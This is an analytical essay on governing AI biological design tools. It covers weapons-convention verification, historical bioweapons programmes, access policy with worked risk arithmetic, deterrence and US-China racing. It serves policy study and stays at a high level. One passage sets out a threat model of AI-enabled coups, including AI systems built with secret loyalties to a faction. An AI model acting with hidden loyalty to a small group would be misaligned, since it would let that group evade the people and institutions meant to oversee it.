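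Nobody formally checks compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. Negotiators spent six years on a protocol with mandatory declarations and inspections, but the United States rejected it in August 2001. A working group has been trying again since the treaty's last review conference in 2022. It decides by consensus, so every country has a veto. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) names Iran and Russia as the two countries that had recently objected. By 18 August the group had provisionally agreed on 90.6% of its report, but verification was still in dispute. The delegates agree that next year's review conference should set up another group to discuss verification. They meet again on 7 December.

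The group's chairman warned in August that AI and biology were advancing faster than governments' ability to prevent misuse. He wants countries to be able to act on some decisions immediately in 2027, because they might otherwise have to wait until the following review conference in 2032. Several generations of AI tools will probably appear in that time.

A country can leave the treaty by giving three months' notice and an explanation to the UN Security Council. None has done so, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). This suggests that countries support the norm, but it is weaker evidence that they comply with the treaty, since a government that wants a secret weapon has little reason to announce that it is leaving.

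The Soviet Union signed the treaty in April 1972, a few months after its leaders had approved the expansion of their programme, and then hid the violation for years. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who defected from Biopreparat in 1989, revealed that the programme was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. The programme continued after this discovery, even though American and British leaders, ministers and ambassadors pressed the Soviet government about it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991.

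Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet biological weapons programme had existed, and Russia agreed to open its military facilities. Russian negotiators then stalled until the talks collapsed in 1996, and three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014. Foreign governments gained more access to the civilian facilities by paying to convert them to peaceful work. A government could therefore conceal a weapons programme under the Biological Weapons Convention, at least in a closed society, and might continue it after other governments found out.

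### The American projects of 2001

Even an open society with no wish to attack anyone can also create suspicion. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed three secret American projects. The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to reproduce a modified strain of anthrax made by Russian scientists and test whether the American vaccine worked against it, because it had failed to get a sample from Moscow. The CIA had a model of a Soviet biological bomb built and tested because it feared that somebody was selling the original. The Defense Department had built a small production plant, which made only harmless substitutes, to learn how easily others could build one and whether doing so would leave recognisable signs.

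RFE/RL (2001) reported that the White House acknowledged the research and called it purely defensive. That could well be true of all three projects, because each addressed a question that a defender would want answered. But the projects dealt with a dangerous strain, a bomb and a factory, all of which an attacker would also want.

Lawyers disagreed in particular about whether the treaty allowed the bomb. The treaty allows biological agents for peaceful purposes but forbids equipment "designed to use" them for hostile purposes or in war. Critics argued that the second rule has no exceptions, so a defensive motive wouldn't excuse a working copy of a weapon. Intelligence officials replied that the model had no fuse and couldn't operate as a bomb. Brugger's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* reports that a former chief lawyer of the US arms control agency called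 the government's reading a "gross misrepresentation" of the treaty.

Most governments said little in public. One European official told Brugger that the disclosures would make it easier for other countries to present questionable work as legitimate biodefence. James Leonard, who led the American delegation that negotiated the treaty, thought a marginal violation rarely becomes a big issue unless some country has another reason to raise it.

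In his 2004 article *Biological Threat Assessment*, Tucker takes the damage more seriously. He argues that if Iran had secretly carried out the same three projects, the United States would almost certainly have accused it of breaking the treaty. Governments can't see one another's intentions, so they react to capabilities, and a programme that makes one country feel safer can frighten its rivals into starting their own. Tucker calls this a "biological security dilemma". *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* also concludes that such threat assessments make attacks more likely, by weakening the norm against deliberately spreading disease.

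The historical evidence that suspicion drives weapons programmes is mixed. After President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, the United States used a double agent to tell the Soviet Union falsely that it was continuing in secret. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that a history by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas linked the deception to a possible expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. Two years later, Leitenberg concluded from interviews that the deception hadn't affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. Both findings may be right, since Soviet leaders could have decided to cheat for other reasons and then produced more anthrax because they believed the lie.

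Exclusive access to a design tool could make the dilemma worse. A biodefence agency might use the tool to predict which new threats an enemy could create, and a rival without the tool could not easily tell how far the work had gone. Tucker doubts that such predictions help much, because analysts tend to assume that an enemy would solve a problem the way they would. He prefers treatments that work against many diseases, and laboratories and factories that can respond quickly to whatever threat appears. AI could help with both, and neither requires making a new threat first.

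### Whether rivals could defend themselves

In *Pathogens as Weapons*, Koblentz (2004) argues that biological warfare strongly favours the attacker. At the time, a new vaccine for biodefence typically took eight to ten years to develop, much longer than an attacker needed. The first COVID-19 vaccines took far less time, but even that would be a long wait for a country under attack.

Much of the attacker's advantage comes from surprise. Koblentz calls this dependence on surprise an "Achilles' heel", because good intelligence about a weapon gives the defender time to organise a medical response. That response, along with general defences such as air filtration, gives the defender some protection even if it can't match the attacker's biological design tool.

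Exclusive control probably does the most harm here because it can keep the same tool from a rival's vaccine designers. A government that shared the tool's defensive uses and kept only the most dangerous ones private would lose much of its military advantage and give other countries some evidence that it wasn't seeking one. Other countries would be less likely to believe this of a government that refused to share even vaccine designs.

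### Whether a government would use the weapon

Pannu's point that a pandemic virus would endanger the attacker's own people applies here too. Some biological weapons avoid this problem because they don't spread between people, but weather and delayed effects still make their results uncertain. Wealthy countries also have other ways to fight. Koblentz explains that the United States gave up its biological weapons partly because it had strong nuclear and conventional forces, and partly because it feared that other countries would copy a cheap and destructive weapon.

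Koblentz disagrees with the economist Thomas Schelling, who once called biological weapons "ridiculous" and thought nobody would want them, even if an enemy had them. The Soviet Union expanded its programme soon after the United States ended its own, and by 2002 the number of countries suspected of developing biological weapons had risen from four to thirteen. Suspicion doesn't prove that a country was developing them, and countries might want such weapons for bad reasons. But Koblentz makes a persuasive case that the weapons' value depends on the government. A government that is satisfied with its position has little to gain from them, while one that wants to change the international order by force may be willing to break a treaty for a surprise weapon.

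Biological weapons are less useful than nuclear weapons for threatening a rival. To be believed, a government has to reveal something about the weapon, and the rival can then prepare. Nuclear weapons don't have this problem to the same degree, because a country can't vaccinate its people against them. A rival with nuclear weapons may also use them to retaliate for a biological attack once it works out who was responsible.

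Tucker (2002), in *In the Shadow of Anthrax*, also writes that people's revulsion at using disease as a weapon is one reason armies have rarely done so. AI doesn't obviously change that revulsion, but it could weaken the practical objections if it made biological weapons more predictable, as Sandbrink feared. The most likely danger may therefore be that a government with a long lead keeps a secret reserve in case of war, and its rivals try to match it.

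### RAND's exercises

RAND has explored how American officials might respond to such a race. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions with 119 participants, including senior government officials, analysts and subject experts. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases an AI-generated virus, causing a global pandemic, and several states and other groups are racing to acquire similar weapons.

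In each exercise in this RAND series, participants play members of the committee of senior officials that advises the US president on national security. They discuss what the crisis means, consider options from their staff and recommend a response.

The participants' advice depended partly on judgements about the technology, such as whether AI merely strengthens existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally. It also depended on policy judgements, which included whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people and governments most likely to misuse them, and what should count as grounds for escalation. The participants gave the highest priority to better disease surveillance and early warning. The proposed capabilities listed by Shenk and colleagues also include stronger intelligence and counterintelligence, and ways to monitor the spread of weapons.

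RAND wrote a race for AI-designed weapons into the scenario, so these results don't show that states would race for them. The exercises also can't give the probability of a race, and Girven, who co-wrote the report, describes the purpose of the series as "not prediction but preparedness". People who play American officials also reveal little about what leaders in Beijing or Moscow would do.

An exercise can still show which facts officials would need in a crisis and wouldn't have. In this one, experienced participants facing the same events gave different advice depending on how much they thought AI added, which is also the least certain estimate in the argument about exclusive control. RAND could learn more by running two versions of the scenario, one in which only the United States has the advanced tool and one in which its allies have it too. If officials in the first version were more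 willing to start a secret threat assessment, that would be some evidence that exclusive control changes behaviour, though only among people who know they are in a game.

In *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*, Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026) drew on five expert workshops to propose a research agenda on how AI affects arms races and the balance between attack and defence. They are particularly concerned about competition between the United States and China.

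### A company or a faction

A small group, rather than a whole government, could control the tool. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) worry in *AI-enabled coups* that a few senior people in an AI company or a government could gain exclusive access to AI that surpasses human experts at developing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and attacking computers, and then use it to seize power. Their argument is about systems much more capable than today's design tools, and biology is only a small part of it.

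A biological weapon would be poorly suited to a coup, because the plotters would have to live among the people they had infected and would need some of them to keep the country running. Company leaders attempting such a coup would also need laboratories, factories and many willing staff, and other companies and the government would have strong reasons to stop them. Other abilities on Davidson and colleagues' list seem more useful for taking over a country.

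A more immediate problem with company control is that managers choose who gets to defend themselves. *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this point about the restricted release of Claude Mythos. Keeping the model from the public reduced the risk of misuse, but it also let a few private individuals decide which institutions could prepare for state-level threats. A company that gave a biological tool to one country's defence laboratories and refused it to another's would be making foreign policy, whatever its reasons.

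A faction inside a government could more plausibly hold a weapon, because it may already control laboratories and military units. The Soviet programme came close to this. Leitenberg attributes its survival mainly to a small group of senior scientists, military officers and defence-industry officials. Soviet documents show that Mikhail Gorbachev knew the programme existed and falsely denied it to foreign leaders, but military officials also habitually lied to him about it. Yeltsin promised to dismiss the officers in charge, who had advised him to continue the programme, but he didn't.

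Koblentz concludes from such cases that secrecy generally protects a weapons programme from foreign enemies, but also protects the people who run it from their own government. A president who restricts an AI tool to one secret agency might therefore know less about its use than the president of a country where many civilian laboratories use it too.

### Sharing control with allies and developers

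A government with exclusive control could reassure others by giving up some of it. Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to share their strongest systems with several parties. Tucker wanted the United States to assess biological threats jointly with Canada and the European Union under formal oversight, instead of through occasional projects. Scientists from another country would then be in the laboratory and could object if the work became offensive.

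Governments could share a design tool in two main ways. If each ally had its own copy, none could cut off the others, but any of them could use its copy in secret. If certain uses required approval from two governments, each could stop the other's weapons work, but a slow or hostile partner could also delay or block a vaccine project. Joint approval makes more sense for a short list of the riskiest uses, with a deadline and a faster procedure for outbreaks. The AI Biosecurity Lab in Britain will have access to several American models, but this doesn't give Britain a say in how the American government uses them.

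Sharing a tool only among allies also does little to reassure other countries, and to Russia or China it may look much like an American monopoly. Tucker hoped to include Russia in joint biodefence work, but it wouldn't share its modified anthrax strain or open its military laboratories. Joint work on vaccines is probably easier to offer a rival than joint work on threats, because it reveals fewer weaknesses.

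A developer can refuse to let a government use its tool for weapons research. Refusal could be quite effective if the government depended on a hosted tool that only one company made. The government could respond by ordering the company to cooperate, hiring its staff or training another tool. Refusal would then delay the programme and mean that more people learned about it, which could be useful even if refusal didn't stop the programme.

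Davidson and colleagues also advise governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, partly to reduce the danger that one of them has built secret loyalties into its AI. But a company's refusal to do weapons work would then have less effect, because an agency could ask another supplier. Developers could address this by agreeing to the same ban on weapons work, defined narrowly enough to allow vaccine research.

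### Records, declarations and oversight

Whoever hosts a design tool can record every request, including those from a government agency. Reviewers with security clearances, chosen by a legislature or an ally, could then compare the requests with the agency's stated projects. Suppose the agency ran 10,000 projects and the reviewers checked the requests from 200 of them, chosen at random. If 1% of the projects were illegal and the reviewers could recognise them, they would have an 87% chance of finding at least one. If only one project were illegal, the chance would be 2%. Random checks would probably reveal a large illegal programme but miss a small one, so reviewers should also look closely at the riskiest requests.

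Records of how a government agency used a biological design tool would be sensitive because they would show which threats worried the government most. They would also be incomplete if the agency had its own copy of the model's weights and could turn off logging. The risk of incomplete records is a good reason for governments to use hosted tools under the same rules as other customers, or to let an independent body run the computers that hold the government's copy.

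Legislators could oversee the rest of the programme. Tucker found that each US agency judged whether its own biodefence work complied with the treaty. He proposed a review board drawn from several departments, and detailed reports on secret projects to the intelligence committees in Congress. The need for clear rules was evident in 2001. A Defense Department spokeswoman said Congress had received the appropriate briefings, but Tucker writes that nobody had told Congress when the secret studies began to exceed the government's own limits on defensive research. The president's National Security Council staff were not fully informed about some of the work.

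Oversight can still fail if senior officials act in bad faith or agencies protect one another. Tucker points to the memorandum in which the Justice Department argued that the president could disregard laws against torture. He would also have the president publicly promise not to create more dangerous pathogens merely to study possible threats, with rare exceptions for testing drugs or vaccines against something another country had already made. A similar promise could require a biodefence agency to get the president's written approval before using an AI tool to design a new threat.

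Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have agreed to declare their biodefence work each year, but the United States left out all three projects that became public in 2001. Tucker wanted the United States to list every project, including secret ones, without the technical details that could help someone build a weapon. Governments could also declare which restricted design tools and datasets their biodefence agencies use. Nobody could check that a list was complete, but if an undeclared project were later found, the government would have to explain why it had hidden the project as well as what it was for.

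Inspections would provide stronger evidence, but even their supporters accept that inspectors couldn't reliably detect every violation, because countries would insist on protecting military and commercial secrets. Supporters argue that a small chance of discovery is enough to deter most countries, and that chance accumulates. A programme with a 10% chance of discovery each year has an 88% chance of being discovered within twenty years. Koblentz thinks a determined government would accept the risk. In 2025 the United States invited other countries to join an initiative on AI and verification, according to SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm. AI might help inspectors notice suspicious patterns, but a suspected country is unlikely to trust findings from a rival's software.

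The outside world learned most about the Soviet programme from people who had worked in it. Tucker therefore recommends confidential ways for scientists to report illegal work, and legal protection for those who do. AI could weaken this check. Davidson and colleagues warn that leaders could replace human staff with AI systems loyal only to them. A tool that did the work of a hundred scientists would remove a hundred people who might have objected. Records of the tool's use could then be the best evidence left, so governments should keep them where the programme's managers can't delete them.

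## The case for few holders and the case for many

People disagree about the most powerful biological design tools, and largely about whether it would be worse to let one reach someone who wants to start a pandemic or to keep it from people who would use it to prevent one. Hardly anyone wants to restrict access to every tool, or to release every tool without conditions.

### The case for few holders

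Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, calls for limits on who can get the tools, data and materials that might help someone make a virus that spreads between people. Anthropic already restricts some of its own technology for this reason. In August 2026, according to Axios, the company announced that Claude had designed proteins that attach to 14 different targets, an important step in developing drugs. But Anthropic doesn't offer protein design and other research biology to general users of its most capable model.

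The argument for few holders has four premises:

1. One successful attack could do enormous harm.
2. The more people hold a tool, the more likely it is that one of them will misuse it.
3. Defenders can't count on stopping an attack once it has begun.
4. A developer can widen access later, but can't take back a release.

If all four are true, a developer should start with few holders and add more only when there is good reason to think it safe.

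Guerra points out that almost all modern bioterrorist attacks used substances that don't pass from person to person, and that they harmed dozens of people at a time. A contagious virus could harm far more people. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues put reported COVID-19 deaths at 7 million or more and cite an estimate that the world lost $13.8 trillion of output through 2024. The RAND report that Guerra led, also from August 2026, considers only events about ten times as large as COVID-19 or worse, according to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026). If such an event killed 70 million people, even a 1-in-10,000 annual chance of it would amount to 7,000 expected deaths a year.

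The second premise is partly arithmetic. If each holder has an independent one-in-a-million chance of misusing a tool in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is about 0.1% with 1,000 holders and about 9.5% with 100,000. The real increase could be smaller, because many of the extra holders would have had a similar tool anyway and few could do the laboratory work. It could also be larger, because a developer who picks the first 1,000 carefully will probably know much less about the next 99,000, and general-purpose models might make more of the extra holders capable of harm. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) reports controlled trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds produced significantly stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons when they had a leading AI model, though turning a plan into a weapon would take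 much more work.

On the third premise, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues think biology favours the attacker, because organisms copy themselves while defence is expensive, slow to react and divided among many institutions. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a summary of RAND research on attack and defence, finds that defenders are ahead in only one respect. They have more money, better facilities and access to open science, while attackers have to work in secret. A powerful tool that anyone can download might reduce that advantage, but so might heavy restrictions, because open science is part of the advantage.

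The fourth premise is true of any download, but it matters less when somebody else is about to release an equivalent.

### The case for many holders

Biohub and the researchers who protested when Google DeepMind withheld AlphaFold 3's code favour open release. Edward You doesn't call for every tool to be open, but his emphasis on AI's defensive uses supports giving defenders more access.

Their case also has four premises:

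1. Good defences come from many independent teams.
2. Secrecy hides mistakes and makes rivals expect the worst.
3. Restrictions wear off, often within months.
4. A government or company that alone holds a powerful tool may be tempted to use it against others.

If these claims are true, developers should share tools widely, and governments should put most of their effort into defences that work no matter who has the tools.

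The first premise doesn't depend on anyone planning an attack. Guerra quotes a saying in biosecurity that nature is the world's worst bioterrorist, though she thinks it may soon be out of date. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.7 million undiscovered viruses in mammals and birds, and note that farming and new settlements keep bringing people closer to those animals. A restriction that slows vaccine research therefore causes deaths even without an attack. Nobody has measured how many deaths a restriction would prevent or cause, but suppose one prevented all 7,000 of the expected deaths in the earlier calculation and delayed treatments that would have saved 10,000 people a year. It would cause more deaths than it prevented, although someone who gives extra weight to avoiding a worldwide catastrophe might still accept it.

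Guerra also points out that biology differs from nuclear technology. American policymakers treated information about nuclear weapons and reactors as secret from the moment someone produced it. Biologists work mostly for the benefit of society, and they publish far more of what they do. Applying nuclear-style secrecy to biology would therefore obstruct much harmless work.

The second and fourth premises come largely from people who were writing about something else. Jonathan Tucker proposed joint work with allies in response to secret biodefence projects, and Davidson and colleagues want several parties to share control of advanced AI. Both proposals are far more restrictive than open release. Their arguments are good reasons against a single holder but weaker reasons for 100,000 holders, since ten governments that watch one another might remove much of the suspicion and temptation.

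The third and fourth premises also conflict when applied to the same tool. If imitators can copy a tool within six months, its owner has little time to exploit a monopoly. If the owner can stay ahead for years, perhaps because it holds measurements nobody else has, a restriction can also work for years. Someone who favours wide access can still use both premises, but for different tools. The third is strongest for tools that developers can train on public data, and the fourth for tools that depend on private data.

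### An invented comparison

An example with invented numbers can help show where the two sides disagree. Suppose a developer can give a powerful new tool either to 100 vetted holders or to 10,000 people with few checks.

| Input | Narrow access | Wide access |
|---|---|---|
| Number of holders | 100 | 10,000 |
| Yearly chance that any one holder misuses the tool | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
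| Yearly chance that a state misuses it | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Share of the harm that defences prevent | 20% | 50% |

A state is more likely to misuse the tools under narrow access, because a state with a monopoly has more to gain and faces less prepared rivals. Defences are better under wide access because more teams work on them. A supporter of narrow access could dispute both claims.

The yearly risk is then:

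(holders × chance per holder + chance of state misuse) × (1 − share of harm prevented)

Simple addition is accurate enough here because the chances are small. Narrow access gives (0.01% + 0.4%) × 0.8, or about 0.33%. Wide access gives (1% + 0.2%) × 0.5, or 0.60%. Narrow access therefore does as much harm as one attack without defences about every 300 years, and wide access as much as one about every 170 years.

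Narrow access is safer with these inputs. The next table changes one input at a time by a factor of two in favour of wide access.

| Change | Narrow | Wide | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33% | 0.60% | Narrow |
| Half as many holders under each policy | 0.32% | 0.35% | Narrow |
| Half the chance of misuse per holder | 0.32% | 0.35% | Narrow |
| Twice the chance of state misuse under each policy | 0.65% | 0.70% | Narrow |
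| Half as much harm gets past defences under wide access (25%, not 50%) | 0.33% | 0.30% | Wide |

Only the last change reverses the ranking. Defences reduce harm from both states and individuals, so halving what gets past them halves the total harm, while each of the other changes affects only part of it.

But this argument holds only if wide access is what improves the defences. If a government paid for the same vaccines and warning systems under narrow access, so that only 25% of the harm got through either way, the risk would be about 0.10% with narrow access and 0.30% with wide access, and narrow access would again be safer. The case for many holders therefore depends heavily on how much the extra holders add to defence.

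A larger change to another input can also reverse the ranking. Wide access would be safer if the chance of misuse per holder were below about 1 in 2.2 million and everything else stayed as in the first table. Informed people could easily disagree about that chance by a factor of ten, because there are so few known cases. The example leaves out laboratory accidents, which wide access would probably increase, and ordinary medical benefits, which it would increase.

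### Between the two

Suppose the developer in the example chose 1,000 vetted holders in several countries. If the chance of misuse per holder stayed the same, the state's chance were 0.3% and defences prevented 45% of the harm, the risk would be (0.1% + 0.3%) × 0.55, or 0.22%, which is lower than under either of the original policies. The risk is lower because the first thousand teams are assumed to supply most of the improvement in defence, while every extra holder adds the same amount of danger. The assumption about defence seems plausible if the developer chooses good laboratories first, but it would fail if the best ideas came from people the developer hadn't thought to admit.

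One middle course is to restrict only the riskiest tools, as NTI's risk levels and the thresholds proposed by Berke and colleagues would do. Most researchers would then notice little difference. If five tools out of 100 each accounted for 18% of the danger, restricting those five would remove 90% of it and leave the other 95 tools open. If the raters recognised only three of the five, the restriction would remove 54%. This approach therefore needs good ratings before release, which few developers can produce.

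It may be easier to agree on the rules now than later. Guerra wrote in September 2026 that AI models couldn't yet design viruses that infect people, and that the published work on viruses that infect bacteria required elite scientists with excellent laboratories. A rule that applied only to tools able to design human viruses would have restricted few or no tools at the time. She also told Axios that drug companies already keep many of their tools and data private, and that open tools and data, including those from universities, concern her more. Universities would therefore have to make more of the changes, though they have less money to pay for them.

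Allies could also share restricted tools among themselves. This may appeal to people who worry about both restricting access too much and sharing too widely, because an alliance could give its vaccine laboratories the tool while keeping the weights off the public web.

However, a border is a poor way to separate trusted users from everyone else. According to Kaelber's *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (2026), the users in the five cases of possible misuse that Anthropic disclosed in September had hidden which countries they were in. An allied programme would have to verify institutions and projects rather than rely on where a request seems to come from. Guerra adds that neither access controls nor an early-warning system will work if they cover only half the world. Allies could partly address this by sharing the tool among themselves but giving the resulting vaccines, tests and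 outbreak warnings to everyone, which would also give other countries less reason to suspect a weapons programme.

A developer could also restrict a tool for a fixed time while people build defences, but some defences take far longer to build than most restrictions last. RAND's August report proposes nine defences, and ScholarPeer reports that the hardest would take more than four years. A fixed restriction would allow enough time to build those only if nobody else could copy the tool during that period.

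The developer would also have to decide how the restriction ends. If it ends automatically, the tool may become public before the defences are ready. If the developer can extend it at will, a temporary restriction may become permanent. A reasonable compromise would be to let the restriction end unless an outside reviewer publishes a reason to extend it, and to limit each extension to a few months. Excluded scientists would then at least have a date to plan around and could respond to the reviewer's reason for any extension.

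### Three kinds of deterrence

Neither narrow nor wide access can prevent every attempt, so the two reports of August 2026 also ask how to persuade people not to attack. An attacker who weighs costs and benefits will go ahead only if:

chance of success × gain > cost of the attempt + chance of being identified × punishment

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues describe three kinds of deterrence, each of which changes a different part of an attacker's calculation. Deterrence by denial stops an enemy from getting a weapon or achieving its aim with one, by making the attempt more expensive or less likely to succeed. Deterrence by punishment threatens an attacker with isolation or massive retaliation. Deterrence by resilience reduces what an attacker gains, because the target country limits the damage and recovers quickly.

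The three overlap. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues treat a fast vaccine as part of resilience, while Guerra calls it deterrence by denial because it denies the attacker a large effect. The label matters less than whether the attacker knows about the vaccine and believes it will work. Guerra therefore wants governments to demonstrate their defences publicly by helping to contain natural outbreaks anywhere in the world, as CEPI has tried to do with Ebola.

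Sherwood-Randall and colleagues consider denial and punishment insufficient for biology. Investigators may need a long time to find out who was responsible for an attack, or may never convince everyone of their findings. The attacker might also be a group with no territory to retaliate against, or a government willing to take the risk. Their strategy still includes many preventive measures, such as testing AI models, controlling the riskiest data and screening DNA orders, but they doubt that worldwide limits on the technology will hold.

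Instead they want the United States to prepare for every stage of an outbreak. Laboratories would continuously test wastewater for new diseases, hospitals would keep clinical trial teams and contracts ready, and a fund would release emergency money automatically. Biotechnology companies would commit some of their computing and factory capacity in advance, under a system modelled on the one that lets the US military call on civilian aircraft. These measures would also help against natural diseases and accidents, so they are easier to justify than a defence that is useful only against an attack.

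NTI's *AIxBio = Big Promise + New Risks* makes the related argument that using AI for defence can make biological weapons less appealing. This is probably true for an attacker who wants a large effect, but less true for one who would be satisfied with a small outbreak and the fear it caused.

### Why states and lone attackers need different measures

RAND's strategy concentrates on preventing the release of a weapon rather than coping with the aftermath. Its nine defences fall into four classes: controlling access to dangerous information, controlling materials, detecting signs of misuse and deterring attackers. RAND sorted possible attackers into six profiles, from a person or small group with little money to a state whose AI and biology are nearly as advanced as America's. ScholarPeer describes a trade-off in which some attackers, such as groups driven by ideology, are fairly easy to disrupt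 but hard to deter, while others, especially states, are hard to disrupt but easier to deter.

A lone attacker has little money, no laboratory and often no way to replace a supplier or an AI model that refuses to help. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, found that terrorists and other non-state attackers had often tried to use biological weapons but had limited success, because these weapons are complex to make and use. Access checks and DNA screening help keep such attacks difficult. Punishment is much less effective, because an attacker who expects to die has little reason to fear prison.

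A state can train its own tools, make its own materials and employ hundreds of scientists, so the same checks hardly affect it. But it has cities, an economy and leaders who usually want to stay in power, so the threat of retaliation deters it much more. States also want weapons that achieve their aims, and CNAS thought they were unlikely to launch large biological attacks in the near term because the weapons were unwieldy and imprecise. Good defences would make the results of an attack even less certain.

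Several weak barriers can add up to a strong one, but only for people who have to cross them all. Suppose access checks, DNA screening and monitoring each independently stopped half the people who reached them. One lone attacker in eight would get past all three. A state that had its own tools and materials would face only the monitoring, so its chance would be one in two. Adding an equally effective check on customers would reduce the lone attacker's chance to one in sixteen and leave the state's unchanged.

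Barriers may also work better if the people who run them share information. An AI company might notice some odd questions and a DNA manufacturer might receive an unusual order, neither of which would be alarming by itself. RAND suggests that pooling such signs could reveal a pattern. This favours narrow access, because hosted tools leave records, unlike downloaded ones. But many innocent scientists would have their activity compared across several databases. ScholarPeer adds that several of the nine defences would be weaker if the United States acted alone.

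Punishing a state requires convincing evidence of who was responsible. Guerra thinks that early detection and methods for tracing an engineered virus to its source would discourage attackers who expect to be caught. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want to turn an American intelligence research programme on signs of genetic engineering into a permanent service, with a reference library of the signs that particular laboratories leave. Other governments would also have to believe the results. INSS's *Artificial intelligence a double edged sword*, from the US National Defense University, recommends that AI used in support of the Biological Weapons Convention use standard measures and give results that people can interpret, so that other countries will trust them. The accused could easily dismiss an accusation that rests on a secret American model. Giving laboratories in several countries the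 same tracing tools would make that harder, and might also prevent a government from retaliating against the wrong country.

Armies are also preparing to withstand biological attacks. *AI-powered biowarfare is coming; the Army lays plans to ‘fight through’ it* (Patrick Tucker, 2026) describes a US Army strategy to be able, by 2035, to deploy and win in a place contaminated by biological weapons. An enemy state gains less from using these weapons if they don't stop the army it attacks. But a country that wants to use biological weapons also needs to protect its own troops from them, so a rival might see the same preparations as a threat.

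### Racing a rival

Some people reject most restrictions because a rival might not adopt them. They argue that if the United States slows its developers with tests and access checks, China may overtake it and gain stronger tools and defences. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, finds versions of this argument in speeches by President Trump and Vice President Vance and in statements by OpenAI and Google, though these concern AI in general, not biological design tools.

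Abiri objects that countries make one another less safe when they drop their safeguards to win the race. The case for dropping them assumes that a lead will last, that safeguards slow innovation a lot, and that being ahead makes a country more secure. Abiri disputes all three assumptions. A lead may not last, since the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from nine per cent to two in thirteen months. Removing checks on AI models and DNA orders could also make both countries less secure by putting biological weapons within reach of groups that threaten them.

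Another example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose each country's AI programme adds one percentage point to the yearly risk of a pandemic if it has safeguards and two if it doesn't. Diseases cross borders, so both countries face the combined risk, which is 2% if both keep their safeguards, 3% if one drops them and 4% if both do. Suppose each government would accept 1.5 percentage points of extra risk to get ahead, or to avoid falling behind. Dropping its safeguards then seems worthwhile whatever the other does, because it adds only one point. But if both governments drop them, neither gets ahead and the risk doubles from 2% to 4%.

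The result changes if a lead is worth less. If it lasts only a few months and each government values it at half a percentage point, each does better to keep its safeguards even if the other doesn't. The result therefore depends a good deal on Abiri's claim that leads are short. If they are, the case for narrow access is also weaker, since a restriction on a tool loses its effect when rivals catch up.

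Supporters of racing can reply that a government can't control whether its rival keeps its safeguards. In the example, a government that keeps its safeguards while the other drops them faces a 3% risk and falls behind. Even a short lead might be valuable if the country used it to finish a defence first. And some safeguards may slow research a lot while preventing very little, so dropping those would be sensible even without a rival.

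This is a reasonable argument for removing bad safeguards and spending more on defence, but a less persuasive one for removing safeguards in general. A country that skips the safety assessment of a new design tool may get the tool a few weeks earlier, but it will still have to wait for clinical trials and factories before it has a vaccine. Abiri's claim that good rules can speed up innovation is also uncertain, because much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules rather than AI or biology.

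Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want the United States both to stay ahead in AI and biotechnology and to regulate them. They think that overly rigid limits would hold back the technology needed to detect and respond to an attack. To reduce the cost of safeguards, they would give developers that meet the standards tax credits, some protection from lawsuits and priority access to government testing facilities. Research from the Belfer Center also warns that competitive pressure can weaken companies' own safety policies. A government can address this within its own country by applying the same rules to every company, so that careful companies don't lose customers to careless ones.

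Nobody can impose the same rules on the United States and China. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues therefore propose regular talks between them on the spread of dangerous AI-enabled biotechnology, similar to earlier talks on nuclear terrorism. Each government has its own reasons to keep such tools away from terrorists, so the two could make progress without trusting each other's armies. They could start with screening DNA orders, which would protect both countries better if manufacturers in each had to do it.
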